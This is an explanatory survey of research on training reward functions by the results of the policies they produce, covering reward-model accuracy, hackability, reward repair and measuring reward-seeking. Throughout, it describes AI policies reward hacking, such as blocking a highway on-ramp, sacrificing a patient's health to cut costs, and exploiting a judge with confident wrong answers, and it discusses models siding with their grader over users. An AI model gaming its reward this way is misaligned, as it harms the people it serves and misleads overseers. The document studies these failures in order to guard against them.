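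Accuracy and policy quality can also rise together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to train a judge to give better reasons for its choices. It averaged 70.3% on seven accuracy benchmarks, compared with 66.6% to 67.4% for three judges trained by other methods. They then trained a policy on each of the four judges for 100 steps. The most accurate judge produced the best policy on all three tests. On a test of following precise instructions, it raised the policy's score from 84.8 to 87.1, while the other three lowered it slightly.

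Among those three, policy quality followed accuracy less closely. The judge with an average accuracy of 67.2% produced a better policy than the one with 67.4% on two of the three tests. A lead of about three points in accuracy went with a better policy, but a difference of 0.2 points did not predict which policy was better. The *EnGRICH* judge also gave better reasons, so accuracy may not fully explain its success.

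### Errors that help and errors that don't matter

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some errors affect training much more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) divide errors into harmful, benign and beneficial. An error is benign if it barely changes how the policy learns. For example, it usually doesn't matter whether a bad answer scores far below the policy's average or only somewhat below it.

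Errors on very rare answers are also benign, at least for a while. In the theorem, the limit on how likely such an answer can be shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

A beneficial error scores a mediocre answer too low. In the earlier example, wrong, passable and excellent answers are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the starting policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose training uses no KL penalty and each answer has its own parameter. If the scores equal the true values, training at first raises the passable answer's parameter slightly faster than the excellent one's, because the policy gives the passable answer four times as often. The passable answer's probability rises to almost 60% before the excellent answer begins to replace it.

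If the reward model mistakenly gives the passable answer 0, it no longer separates passable answers from wrong ones, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. The policy improves more slowly at first, but it doesn't shift toward the passable answer. Its expected true value reaches 0.9 after about 16 units of training time, compared with about 24 when the scores are correct. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by mediocre answers can be arbitrarily long, though their proof covers only a single prompt and a simple kind of policy.

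They also developed versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. These usually predicted the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### From a poor test to a different objective

Most of the reward models in these experiments, including the ones that produced the best policies, learned from preference labels, so the findings don't show that developers should train rewards on policy results instead. A developer who keeps fitting labels can still build the reward model from the policy's own model family, collect preference pairs on the training prompts, or train a policy briefly on each of a few candidate reward models and keep the one that produces the best policy. The last option uses policy results to choose a reward model, but each candidate is still trained to predict human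 judgments.

These studies varied the data, size, format or origin of the reward model and recorded what happened to the policy. None of them compared a reward fitted to labels with a copy adjusted according to the results of the policies it produces. A direct test would train new policies on both versions, account for the resources used in the adjustment, and have the policies judged by people who had no part in either reward.

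These results show that a high accuracy score is not enough to establish that a reward will train a good policy. In the results of Razin and colleagues and of Shang and colleagues, an imperfect reward also beat the true one for a limited time. Sorg's short-lived fishing agents illustrated the same possibility. A search over rewards could therefore find one that is better than the true reward for a short run, but this doesn't show that the search would be worth the effort or that the reward would remain better in a longer run.

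There is also no dependable way yet to increase variance directly. Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying all the scores increases it but also amplifies the noise in the sampled gradients, and doing so didn't change the results in their preliminary tests. They suggest training reward models to leave wider gaps between good and bad answers. But if a gap were wider than the one that predicts the judges' choices, the reward model would overstate how much the judges agree.

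## Whether a reward trained on results still records preferences

A reward trained on results can overstate how much judges agree or, worse, lose all connection to their judgments. Sorg and colleagues prove that a flexible enough reward can encode any policy. Someone who reads such a reward learns how the designer wanted the agent to behave but not why, and they could have learned the same thing by watching the agent.

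### Encoding a policy as a reward

Start with a table C(o, a) that gives every action a a score in every observed situation o. An agent that picks actions with probability proportional to exp(C) can follow any policy that gives each action some chance, as long as the table has the right scores. Now suppose that the agent instead plans infinitely far ahead, using a model T of its world. It will arrive at the same scores, and therefore the same policy, if its reward is

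R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max C(o′, ·)

T(o′ | o, a) is the model's probability that action a in situation o leads to situation o′, and max C(o′, ·) is the highest score in o′. The sum runs over all possible next situations. The reward leaves out exactly the amount that planning will add for the future.

If a policy scores two actions 1 and 0 in a world with one state and γ = 0.9, the formula gives them rewards of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Planning with these rewards recovers the original scores. Repeating the first action forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and taking the second action once and then the first forever is worth −0.9 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.

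An agent with a planning depth of zero scores actions by immediate reward alone, so its reward is the policy's table of scores. PGRD is then the same as an older method for training policies directly, except that the policy's parameters are called rewards.

The formula works for any model T, however wrong, which is why PGRD could find excellent rewards for the agent whose map left out the walls. But such a reward can fail once the map is corrected. Suppose the two actions above are "right", with a score of 1, and "left", with a score of 0, and the map shows that neither moves the agent. In fact, "left" leads to a second place where the agent can only stay. The agent has no choice there, so any score will do. If the score is 5, the reward for staying is 5 − 0.9 · 5 = 0.5. With the corrected map, going left is worth −0.9 + 0.9 · 5 = 3.6, while going right first and then left is worth 0.1 +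 0.9 · 3.6 = 3.34. The agent now goes left, although the reward encoded a policy of going right.

A reward can also encode the policy of an assistant that gets one score per response, even though the assistant has no later steps to plan for. As in SAIL, optimizing the reward β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] under the KL penalty produces the policy π, provided that the starting policy π₀ gives each of π's responses a nonzero probability. An outcome-trained reward could therefore be little more than a copy of the best policy the search found.

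The theorem shows what a reward can contain, but it doesn't establish which reward a search will find. It also requires a separate score for every action in every situation, so a reward built from a few readable features could encode far fewer policies. Still, it means that good results alone are not evidence that a reward's scores reflect preferences.

### When people judge decisions instead of results

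Training on labels doesn't guarantee a readable record of preferences either, because what the fitted scores mean depends on what people were judging. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Only the clip with the scrape contains a penalty, but they expect most people to prefer it.

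"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proposes that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available actions. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. A clip of two steps toward the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. If people judge by total reward, as is usually assumed, they should split evenly between the clips. But the steps away waste two moves and require two more to undo, so that clip has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret of 0. If people judge by regret, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of them will prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

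*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* works out what happens if people judge by regret but the developer assumes that they add up rewards. Both assumptions have the form

P(c₁ ≻ c₂) = σ(G(c₁) − G(c₂)), with G(c) = Σ g(s, a)

where c₁ and c₂ are the clips and the sum runs over the steps in a clip. If people add up rewards, then g is the reward r. If they judge by regret, g is the optimal advantage

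A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here Q\* is the best return available after taking action a in situation s, and V\* is the best return available from s over all actions. Fitting finds whichever g predicts the labels, and the developer calls that g a reward.

In the example, every step toward the goal has an advantage of 0, including the step that reaches it, and every step away has an advantage of −2. Someone who reads this function as a reward can't tell that anyone wants the agent to reach the goal.

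The function still trains the right policy if the fit is exact. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and all worse actions have negative advantages. If an agent treats the advantage as its reward, the highest return it can get from any situation is therefore 0. This means each action is worth only its immediate reward, so the best actions are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The agent doesn't have to look ahead, which also makes this kind of reward easy to learn from.

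That holds only in the original environment. Suppose a new wall blocks the direct path to the goal. Under the true reward, the agent would walk around the wall, because it loses a point for every step until it arrives. The old advantage function still gives 0 for walking toward the goal, even when the wall stops the agent, and −2 for the sideways step that begins the detour. The agent therefore gets the highest total score by walking into the wall forever.

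Errors in the fit can cause trouble even if nothing changes. When the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to every step's score doesn't change any of the predicted choices. In the example, adding 2 points per step would change each step's score from -1 to 1, and the agent would do best by never reaching the goal. More generally, if an agent can gain learned reward by returning to where it started, it will keep going around. If every loop loses reward, it will try to end the task, even when ending is a mistake.

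The follow-up paper tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. It compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. Including steps after the end of the task in the clips, with a known reward of 0, partly fixes the problem by bringing the best score in each situation closer to 0. Without these steps, the function performed poorly as a reward.

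Whether this matters in practice depends on how people judge behavior. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched clips of a delivery agent in a grid world. The regret model predicted their choices better than the standard model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. The study used a single simple task that the workers had learned beforehand, and the regret model relies on the assumption that people can recognize a good decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

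They also show that labels can leave out how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A judge who always picks the clip with the higher reward will rank a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss. The labels are the same whether a win is worth 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 10. Under the standard assumption, people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is large, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how inconsistent their labels are.

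When an assistant gives a single answer, the advantage differs from the reward only by a harmless constant for each prompt. In a longer conversation, judges may prefer a clarifying question because it leads to a better answer later. The question could then score as high as an excellent answer, and a reader might conclude that people value being asked questions.

### What the scores respond to

Researchers can also examine a learned reward directly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made an early attempt in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using small neural networks and simple games. They fitted the networks to the true reward, so noisy or inconsistent judges could not have caused any errors.

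In one game, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The reward network received images from before and after each move. Michaud and colleagues measured how sensitive its output was to each pixel and found that it depended almost entirely on the second image. The true rule depends on both images, because the agent covers the block when it arrives. They guessed that the network had learned the simpler rule of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise.

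They tested the guess with images that would never occur in the game. When they removed the goal block, the network gave the move a score close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and placed the agent on one of the two, the score was close to 0. With many blocks, it was strongly negative.

A policy trained on this reward nevertheless did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. This was true even in a version of the game with two goal blocks, where the network's outputs were badly wrong but still slightly higher when the agent was on a goal block than when it was elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail completely if the game contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

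In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. Hiding the display made the reward's output much noisier, but a policy trained on that reward still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the two policies earned 712 and 1,746 points. These methods can therefore show what a reward depends on, but not whether a change in its output will matter for the policy.

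More recent work applies similar methods to reward models for language. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) used two techniques that estimate how much each part of a text contributes to its score. The reward models gave higher scores to emotional support and language about reducing harm, and the scores depended on how a text framed these subjects, not just on single words. Longer and more positive responses also scored slightly higher. Christian and colleagues found that scores for one-word answers changed with the wording of the question in ways that resemble human biases, and that reward models overrated common words.

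*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) makes interpretability part of the reward model's design. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often describe them in words. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so a developer can see which ones raised a score and change their weights. This design need not reduce accuracy much. In the RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind scored 73.8, compared with 73.1 for a conventional 8-billion-parameter model, although the best model scored 84.1.

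RewardBench 2 also tests the gaps between scores, using 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among correct ones. The model with the highest overall score got 81.2 on this part and another got 90.6, so these two models often met the standard but not always. An outcome-trained reward could reasonably fail this test, because a designer who wants more variety from a policy that always answers "red" would score "green" higher.

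A recent result suggests that improving a reward for one policy can make it a worse general record of preferences. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a simple reward model to a frozen model that processes images and text. Retraining this reward model on a policy's own outputs, after checking which were correct, made it better at choosing the best of that policy's image captions because it corrected that policy's errors. The reward model also became less accurate on preference benchmarks, which use responses from other sources. The retraining used labels rather than the results of a training run, so this is not a test of the full outer problem.

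### Training new policies on old rewards

If a reward records a goal, a new agent trained on it should learn that goal. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing learned rewards and training new policies on them from scratch.

McKinney and colleagues trained each reward model alongside an original policy. The policy produced clips, a simulated judge compared them using the true reward, and the reward model learned from the comparisons while the policy continued to train. In the main test, the task was to make a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied only the original policy's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each.

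Longer training produced better original policies, but new policies trained from scratch on the resulting reward models did worse. This is probably because a policy that improves quickly soon stops producing bad clips. With 8 million steps, most of the comparisons were between two good clips, so the reward model learned little about bad behavior or how to get from bad to good. New policies start out behaving badly, so they needed that information even though the original policy no longer did.

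A second test used a grid of 400 cells divided into two rooms, with a reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the reward models had little data about it and sometimes gave its cells high scores by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models made accidental high scores less likely. With the average as the reward, every new policy did at least as well as its original, and the original policies performed about the same as before.

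In a smaller grid world, however, longer training did not harm new policies, even though EPIC, the direct measure of distance between rewards, showed the rewards moving further from the true reward. McKinney and colleagues caution that remedies that work in such small experiments may fail at a larger scale.

They argue that a method whose reward works only with its original policy is better described as a way to train that policy than as a way to learn a reward function. This applies equally to rewards fitted to labels and those trained on results, because all the rewards in these experiments came from labels. As with rewards trained on results, one policy determined which of their mistakes training would correct. Retraining from scratch is a suitable test for both kinds, including rewards that developers have repaired after reward hacking.

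Larger tests on language models have had mixed results. Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a different model family barely helped their policy, but the separately pretrained reward model in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* helped a Llama policy substantially. *Cooper* (2025) keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains so that the policy can't exploit a fixed set of errors. The final reward model may suit a trained policy better than one just starting training, so retraining is also worthwhile for methods like this.

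*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of reuse. In PPO training, a second network called the critic predicts how much reward the policy will get. For mathematics problems, this means predicting whether the final answer will be right. Developers normally discard the critic after training, but Li and colleagues froze one and used its predictions as the reward to further train a 4-billion-parameter model.

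Given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the critic scored the correct one higher about 84% of the time. But it also scored longer solutions lower, even when their final answers were equally right or wrong. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning, and its responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps.

They then corrected the scores for length and replaced them with 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. On four tests, the resulting policy averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with an answer checker and 40.0% before this stage of training. They based the corrections on 512 solutions by the policy they were about to train, and the threshold had to suit that particular policy and critic. Across nine versions of the critic from a single training run, the best threshold varied from 0.46 to 1.08, so a score of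 0.8 would count as a right answer with some versions and a wrong one with others.

### Inferring what the designer wanted

Even when a reward can't be read literally or used again, it is still evidence about the person who chose it. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads the agent to behave well in the training environment. In the notation used here, the probability that a designer with objective u chooses the reward r in environment M is

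P(r | u, M) ∝ exp(η · U(r))

U(r) is the expected value of u for the behavior that the agent produces in M when its reward is r. The number η describes how carefully the designer chose. If η is 0, the choice was random, and if it is very large, the designer almost certainly found the best reward. Bayes' rule then turns the choice into evidence about u:

P(u | r, M) ∝ P(u) · exp(η · U(r)) / Σ exp(η · U(r′))

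P(u) is how plausible the objective u was beforehand, and the sum runs over all the rewards r′ that the designer could have chosen. The reward r affects the result only through the behavior it produces. The formula never compares the numbers in r with those in u, so it also covers rewards that look nothing like the designer's values.

Suppose a developer can reward an assistant only for correct answers, or can add a bonus for checking its work. Without the bonus, the assistant is right 60% of the time and checks 10% of its answers. With the bonus, it is right 80% of the time and checks 90%. The developer chooses the bonus. The table compares three objectives that are equally plausible at the start, with η = 5.

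| What the developer values | U without bonus | U with bonus | Chance of choosing the bonus | Probability after seeing the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 73% | 37% |
| Correct answers, plus 0.5 for each check | 0.65 | 1.25 | 95% | 49% |
| Correct answers, minus 0.5 for each check | 0.55 | 0.35 | 27% | 14% |

A literal reader would conclude that the developer values checking. A reader who knows how the assistant responds to the bonus would think this only about as likely as not, because a developer who cares only about correct answers might also offer it. Someone who knew how the agent in the boxes experiment learned could be just as cautious about its reward for half-open boxes.

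The conclusion depends on how often the assistant is right without the bonus. If a reader wrongly believed this was 80% of the time, they would calculate a 59% probability that the developer values checking, instead of 49%.

Further choices can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the developer later trains a more capable model that really is right 80% of the time either way, and leaves out the bonus. Given both choices, the probability that the developer values checking for its own sake falls to 16%, and the probability that the developer values only correct answers rises to 51%. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses this principle to make reward design easier. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers a common objective from all of them.

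The formula also shows where a reward provides no evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so any score for lava would have led to the same behavior there, and the reward is no evidence of whether the designer minds lava. In their experiments, a robot that took the reward literally often crossed lava on new maps, while one that inferred a range of possible objectives and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it. The second approach worked less well when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier that had never encountered lava. Another drawback is that the robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

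An assistant's reward function may score legal advice even if its training included no legal questions. If the developer judged only the policy's answers to other questions, that score results from how the network happens to generalize.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats the chosen reward, the alternatives available to the designer, and the agent's behavior under each as known. For an assistant, a developer would have to keep the prompts, the starting policy, and the training algorithm with its settings, including the KL penalty and the length of the run. The developer should also keep the rejected rewards and their results, because the formula sums over them. Recording only that the policy was "nearly optimal" isn't enough. The robot experiments assumed near-perfect planning, and under that assumption, a reward chosen because it helps a limited learner learn would be misread as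 a preference.

Calculating the sum exactly requires knowing the behavior each alternative reward would have produced. This is quick in a small grid world, but for a large assistant it could require a separate training run for every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also try an approximation that needs less computation. It treats the agent's behavior under the chosen reward as if the designer had demonstrated it. This avoids comparing the chosen reward with others, but the reward then provides no information beyond the behavior it produces.

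If the outer problem uses a program or a fixed judge model as u, the developer can avoid most of this work by saving u. When a person instead picks a favorite from several trained policies, as the self-driving teams did, nobody has written u down. The rejected policies, and any reasons the person gave for rejecting them, are then the best record of what the person wanted.

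## Reward hacking and reward-seeking when results are the training target

Choosing a reward r by its results can stop a policy from raising r at the expense of u, because a reward that allows this does badly in the outer problem. But the outer problem measures only u, so a policy can still raise u at the expense of what people want.

### Which rewards can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare how two reward functions rank policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. For a given environment and set of policies, the rewards are hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

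J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable, and no change of policy can improve one return while lowering the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as each policy is a fixed list of rooms, but it becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen then earns no reward, although its work is worth 1 point to the owner. One that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns an average reward of 0.5 for work worth an average of 0.5 points.

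Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is the normal case. If the set of policies includes all those that can act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. Small changes in a policy's probabilities shift both returns smoothly, so unless one of these conditions holds, some small change will raise one return and lower the other. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help. Useful unhackable pairs always exist for a finite set of policies, but a language model samples its words, so its possible policies don't form a finite set.

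By this standard, even a helpful outer step can make a reward hackable. In the example with wrong, passable and excellent answers, one outer step changed the scores from 0, 0.5 and 1 to −0.147, 0.537 and 1.110. The order stayed the same and the trained policy improved. But the new scores favor a policy that always gives the passable answer, which earns 0.537, over one that gives the excellent answer 52% of the time and the wrong one otherwise, which earns 0.507. Under u, the mixed policy is slightly better, at 0.52 against 0.5. The definition covers every pair of policies, while the outer problem only requires r to work in one kind of training run.

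Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning", and that developers should validate the resulting policy before they deploy it. They add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion, since a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. Their description fits an outcome-trained reward well, because such a reward is a tool for producing a policy. But it gives no reason to trust the policy, because the objective u is also a stand-in for what people want, and the theorem applies to u and what people want too. Validating the policy with u alone checks only whether solving the outer problem produced a policy that scores well on u.

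### When the measure of results is wrong

A small change to the three-answer example shows the effect of a faulty u. Suppose a tenth of the starting policy's wrong answers sound confident, and the judge model that supplies u mistakes them for brilliant answers and scores them 1.5. It scores all other answers correctly. The table shows the best policy with β = 1 for several training rewards.

| Training reward | Average u | Average true value | Share of confident wrong answers |
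|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.375 | 0.300 | 5% |
| True values | 0.473 | 0.420 | 3% |
| u | 0.584 | 0.375 | 14% |
| 3 × u | 1.103 | 0.332 | 51% |
| 10 × u | 1.493 | 0.013 | 99% |

Suppose the designer starts with an accurate label-fitted reward, which gives the second row, and then trains it on results. The outer gradient for the confident wrong answers is +0.036, so their score goes up. With a correct u, the gradient would have been −0.015. Without a KL penalty in the outer problem, the outer objective then favors continuing to the last row and beyond.

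Because u rises with every row of the table, a developer who plots r against u will see no hacking. The failure is now in the gap between u and the true value, which nobody is measuring.

How much the search exploits flaws in u depends on how hard the designer searches. Comparing four candidate rewards puts much less pressure on u than taking thousands of gradient steps. The designer may also be able to use a better measure for u than for r, since the outer problem can consult it less often. For example, careful human judgments of a few hundred responses may catch confident mistakes that a reward model misses. Training on results can then remove real faults from r, but it still pushes the search toward whatever those judges overlook.

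### Correcting a reward as the policy exposes its faults

A policy in training is good at finding a reward's mistakes, and some methods use what it finds to correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written by hand and add a learned correction g. Each round has three steps:

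1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect preferences between that policy's episodes and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Fit g to all the preferences so far and add it to the original reward.

Preferences alone don't determine how to correct a mistake in the reward. If the reward scores a reckless episode 5 and a careful one 3, but people prefer the careful one, the correction g could lower the first score or raise the second. The method favors lowering the first, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from scores that are too high. It also discourages changes to episodes that the original reward already ranked correctly. Both constraints weaken over the rounds, in case the original reward has other kinds of faults.

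Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, each with a reward known to cause hacking.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Give insulin to a diabetes patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
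| Control autonomous cars on a highway | Counts average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars can't merge |
| Water tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

Over three runs per environment, policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or beat those from every other method tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually required fewer preferences. They also outperformed the reference policies. The method still did well when the reference policy was random, so the reference policy needs to provide a useful contrast more than it needs to perform well.

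Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, which is the test that McKinney and colleagues recommend. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance. Training for longer than during the repair maintained or improved traffic performance and improved the pandemic policy, but insulin performance eventually fell. Preferences had corrected the mistakes that policies could find within the original training time, and policies trained for longer apparently found others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair. Rewards trained on outcomes have the same weakness, because they too are corrected only for mistakes that policies find during the original training.

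The labels in these experiments came from the true reward, with some random error, so the judges shared no systematic fault with the original reward. The paper also proves that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that judges compare regret without error and that the data cover every pair of episodes the two policies can produce. It doesn't cover longer training, during which the policy may start to change again.

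*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* corrects the reward during a single training run. Its method, Dynalize, keeps a label-fitted reward model fixed and subtracts penalties:

r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y)

Here h_j is 1 if response y shows the undesirable behavior j and 0 otherwise, and the weight λ is 0.5. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable behaviors that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, written in plain words. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and a penalty lapses once no sampled response triggers it.

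In the experiments, a 35-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps, either to reply to patients as a clinical counselor or to write short stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality.

| Training reward | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

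With the reward model alone, the training score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of counseling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Penalties reduced these habits and produced better policies, although quality still slipped a little from its peak. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the counseling benchmark, which could have favored Dynalize. But when Kimi K3 judged instead, the final score was still higher with penalties (4.06) than without (3.54).

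In a further test, the researchers tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the discovered habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the model. A new policy hacked the retrained model too, mostly through different habits. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after.

In these experiments, a falling benchmark score revealed the hacking because no part of the training optimized that score. If the benchmark had been u in an outer problem, the search would have favored rewards that raised it, whether by improving the counseling or by exploiting the benchmark's judge. Developers who train on results therefore need another measure that is used in neither the inner nor the outer problem, preferably one with different weaknesses.

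### How much a reward would have to convey

Repairs might eventually remove all the important mistakes, but the number required could be enormous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed reward r. The reward depends only on outcomes and approximates what the designer truly values, v. They prove that if the agent's average result is to reach a safety threshold c, then

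I(v; r) ≥ (1/p) · D(c ‖ b)

The left side is the number of bits of information r contains about v. On the right, b is slightly above what an agent would achieve by optimizing a reward unrelated to v, and D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability c and one that does so with probability b. The number p is a capable agent's best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome.

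With c = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe reward needs at least 4 million bits. One judge's pick between two answers supplies at most 1 bit, so the reward needs at least 4 million comparisons. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the reward has to be right about many possible ones. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement might be millions or billions of terabytes.

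The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, which overstates the difficulty. An extension lets groups of outcomes share a value, but still assumes that the groups' values are unrelated. A reward model that can learn a general rule, such as "outcomes in which people die are bad", may need far less information.

The theorem also requires the designer to fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment. An outcome-trained reward doesn't meet this condition, because the designer adjusts it after seeing what policies do. But if u is fixed in advance, the same problem applies to u. A sufficiently flexible r and a powerful search will yield the policy that is best under u, so u must contain all the information. Fresh human judgments of each new policy would keep adding information, and Marklund and colleagues leave that case open.

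Their other main result is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can convey, there is a reward that, when optimized to a limited degree, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. Their limit works like the KL penalty, with optimization strength equal to 1/β. An outer problem that counts only u tends to undo the KL penalty, so training on results can remove the limit that makes a poor objective useful.

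### Does a policy pursue its reward?

A distorted reward affects which behavior training selects. It is more dangerous if the trained model also learns to seek the reward itself, because the model could then look for high-scoring behavior that never occurred in training.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is not what one should expect by default. In a simple policy-gradient method, training updates the policy's parameters θ after each response by

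θ ← θ + α · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) · ∂log π(y | x)/∂θ

where α is the step size and r̄(x) is the average score for the prompt. The score only sets the size and direction of the update. A high score makes the computations that produced the response more likely to occur again, and those computations need not have involved any thought of a score. On this view, reward shapes how a policy thinks without becoming its goal. For example, an agent trained with a reward for collecting a coin at the end of a game level learned to run to the right instead.

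The theorems that prove reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward assume that the agent tries everything, so they don't show that a trained agent will seek reward in practice. Turner makes a comparison with addictive drugs. People who know that a drug would be intensely rewarding can avoid it for that reason, so they never receive the reinforcement that would make them seek it. An agent might likewise never try tampering with its grader.

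The argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which train a policy directly. It doesn't cover agents that plan by calculating future reward, like those in Sorg's experiments, because they choose actions to maximize r by design. Turner also doesn't rule out that a policy could come to value reward. This would happen most directly if a model made some decisions by reasoning about reward and training reinforced that way of deciding. Language models could realistically start out making some decisions this way, because their training data includes a great deal about how developers train language models.

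### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whenever the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that aims for high scores behaves the same way as one that aims to do what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on those beliefs.

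They make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party likes, not how AI models behave. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and R₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

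Δ = log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the users.

The opposing preferences are necessary because models can otherwise infer one party's preferences from another's. In an earlier version, each set of documents described only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions. The researchers checked the final method on three models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

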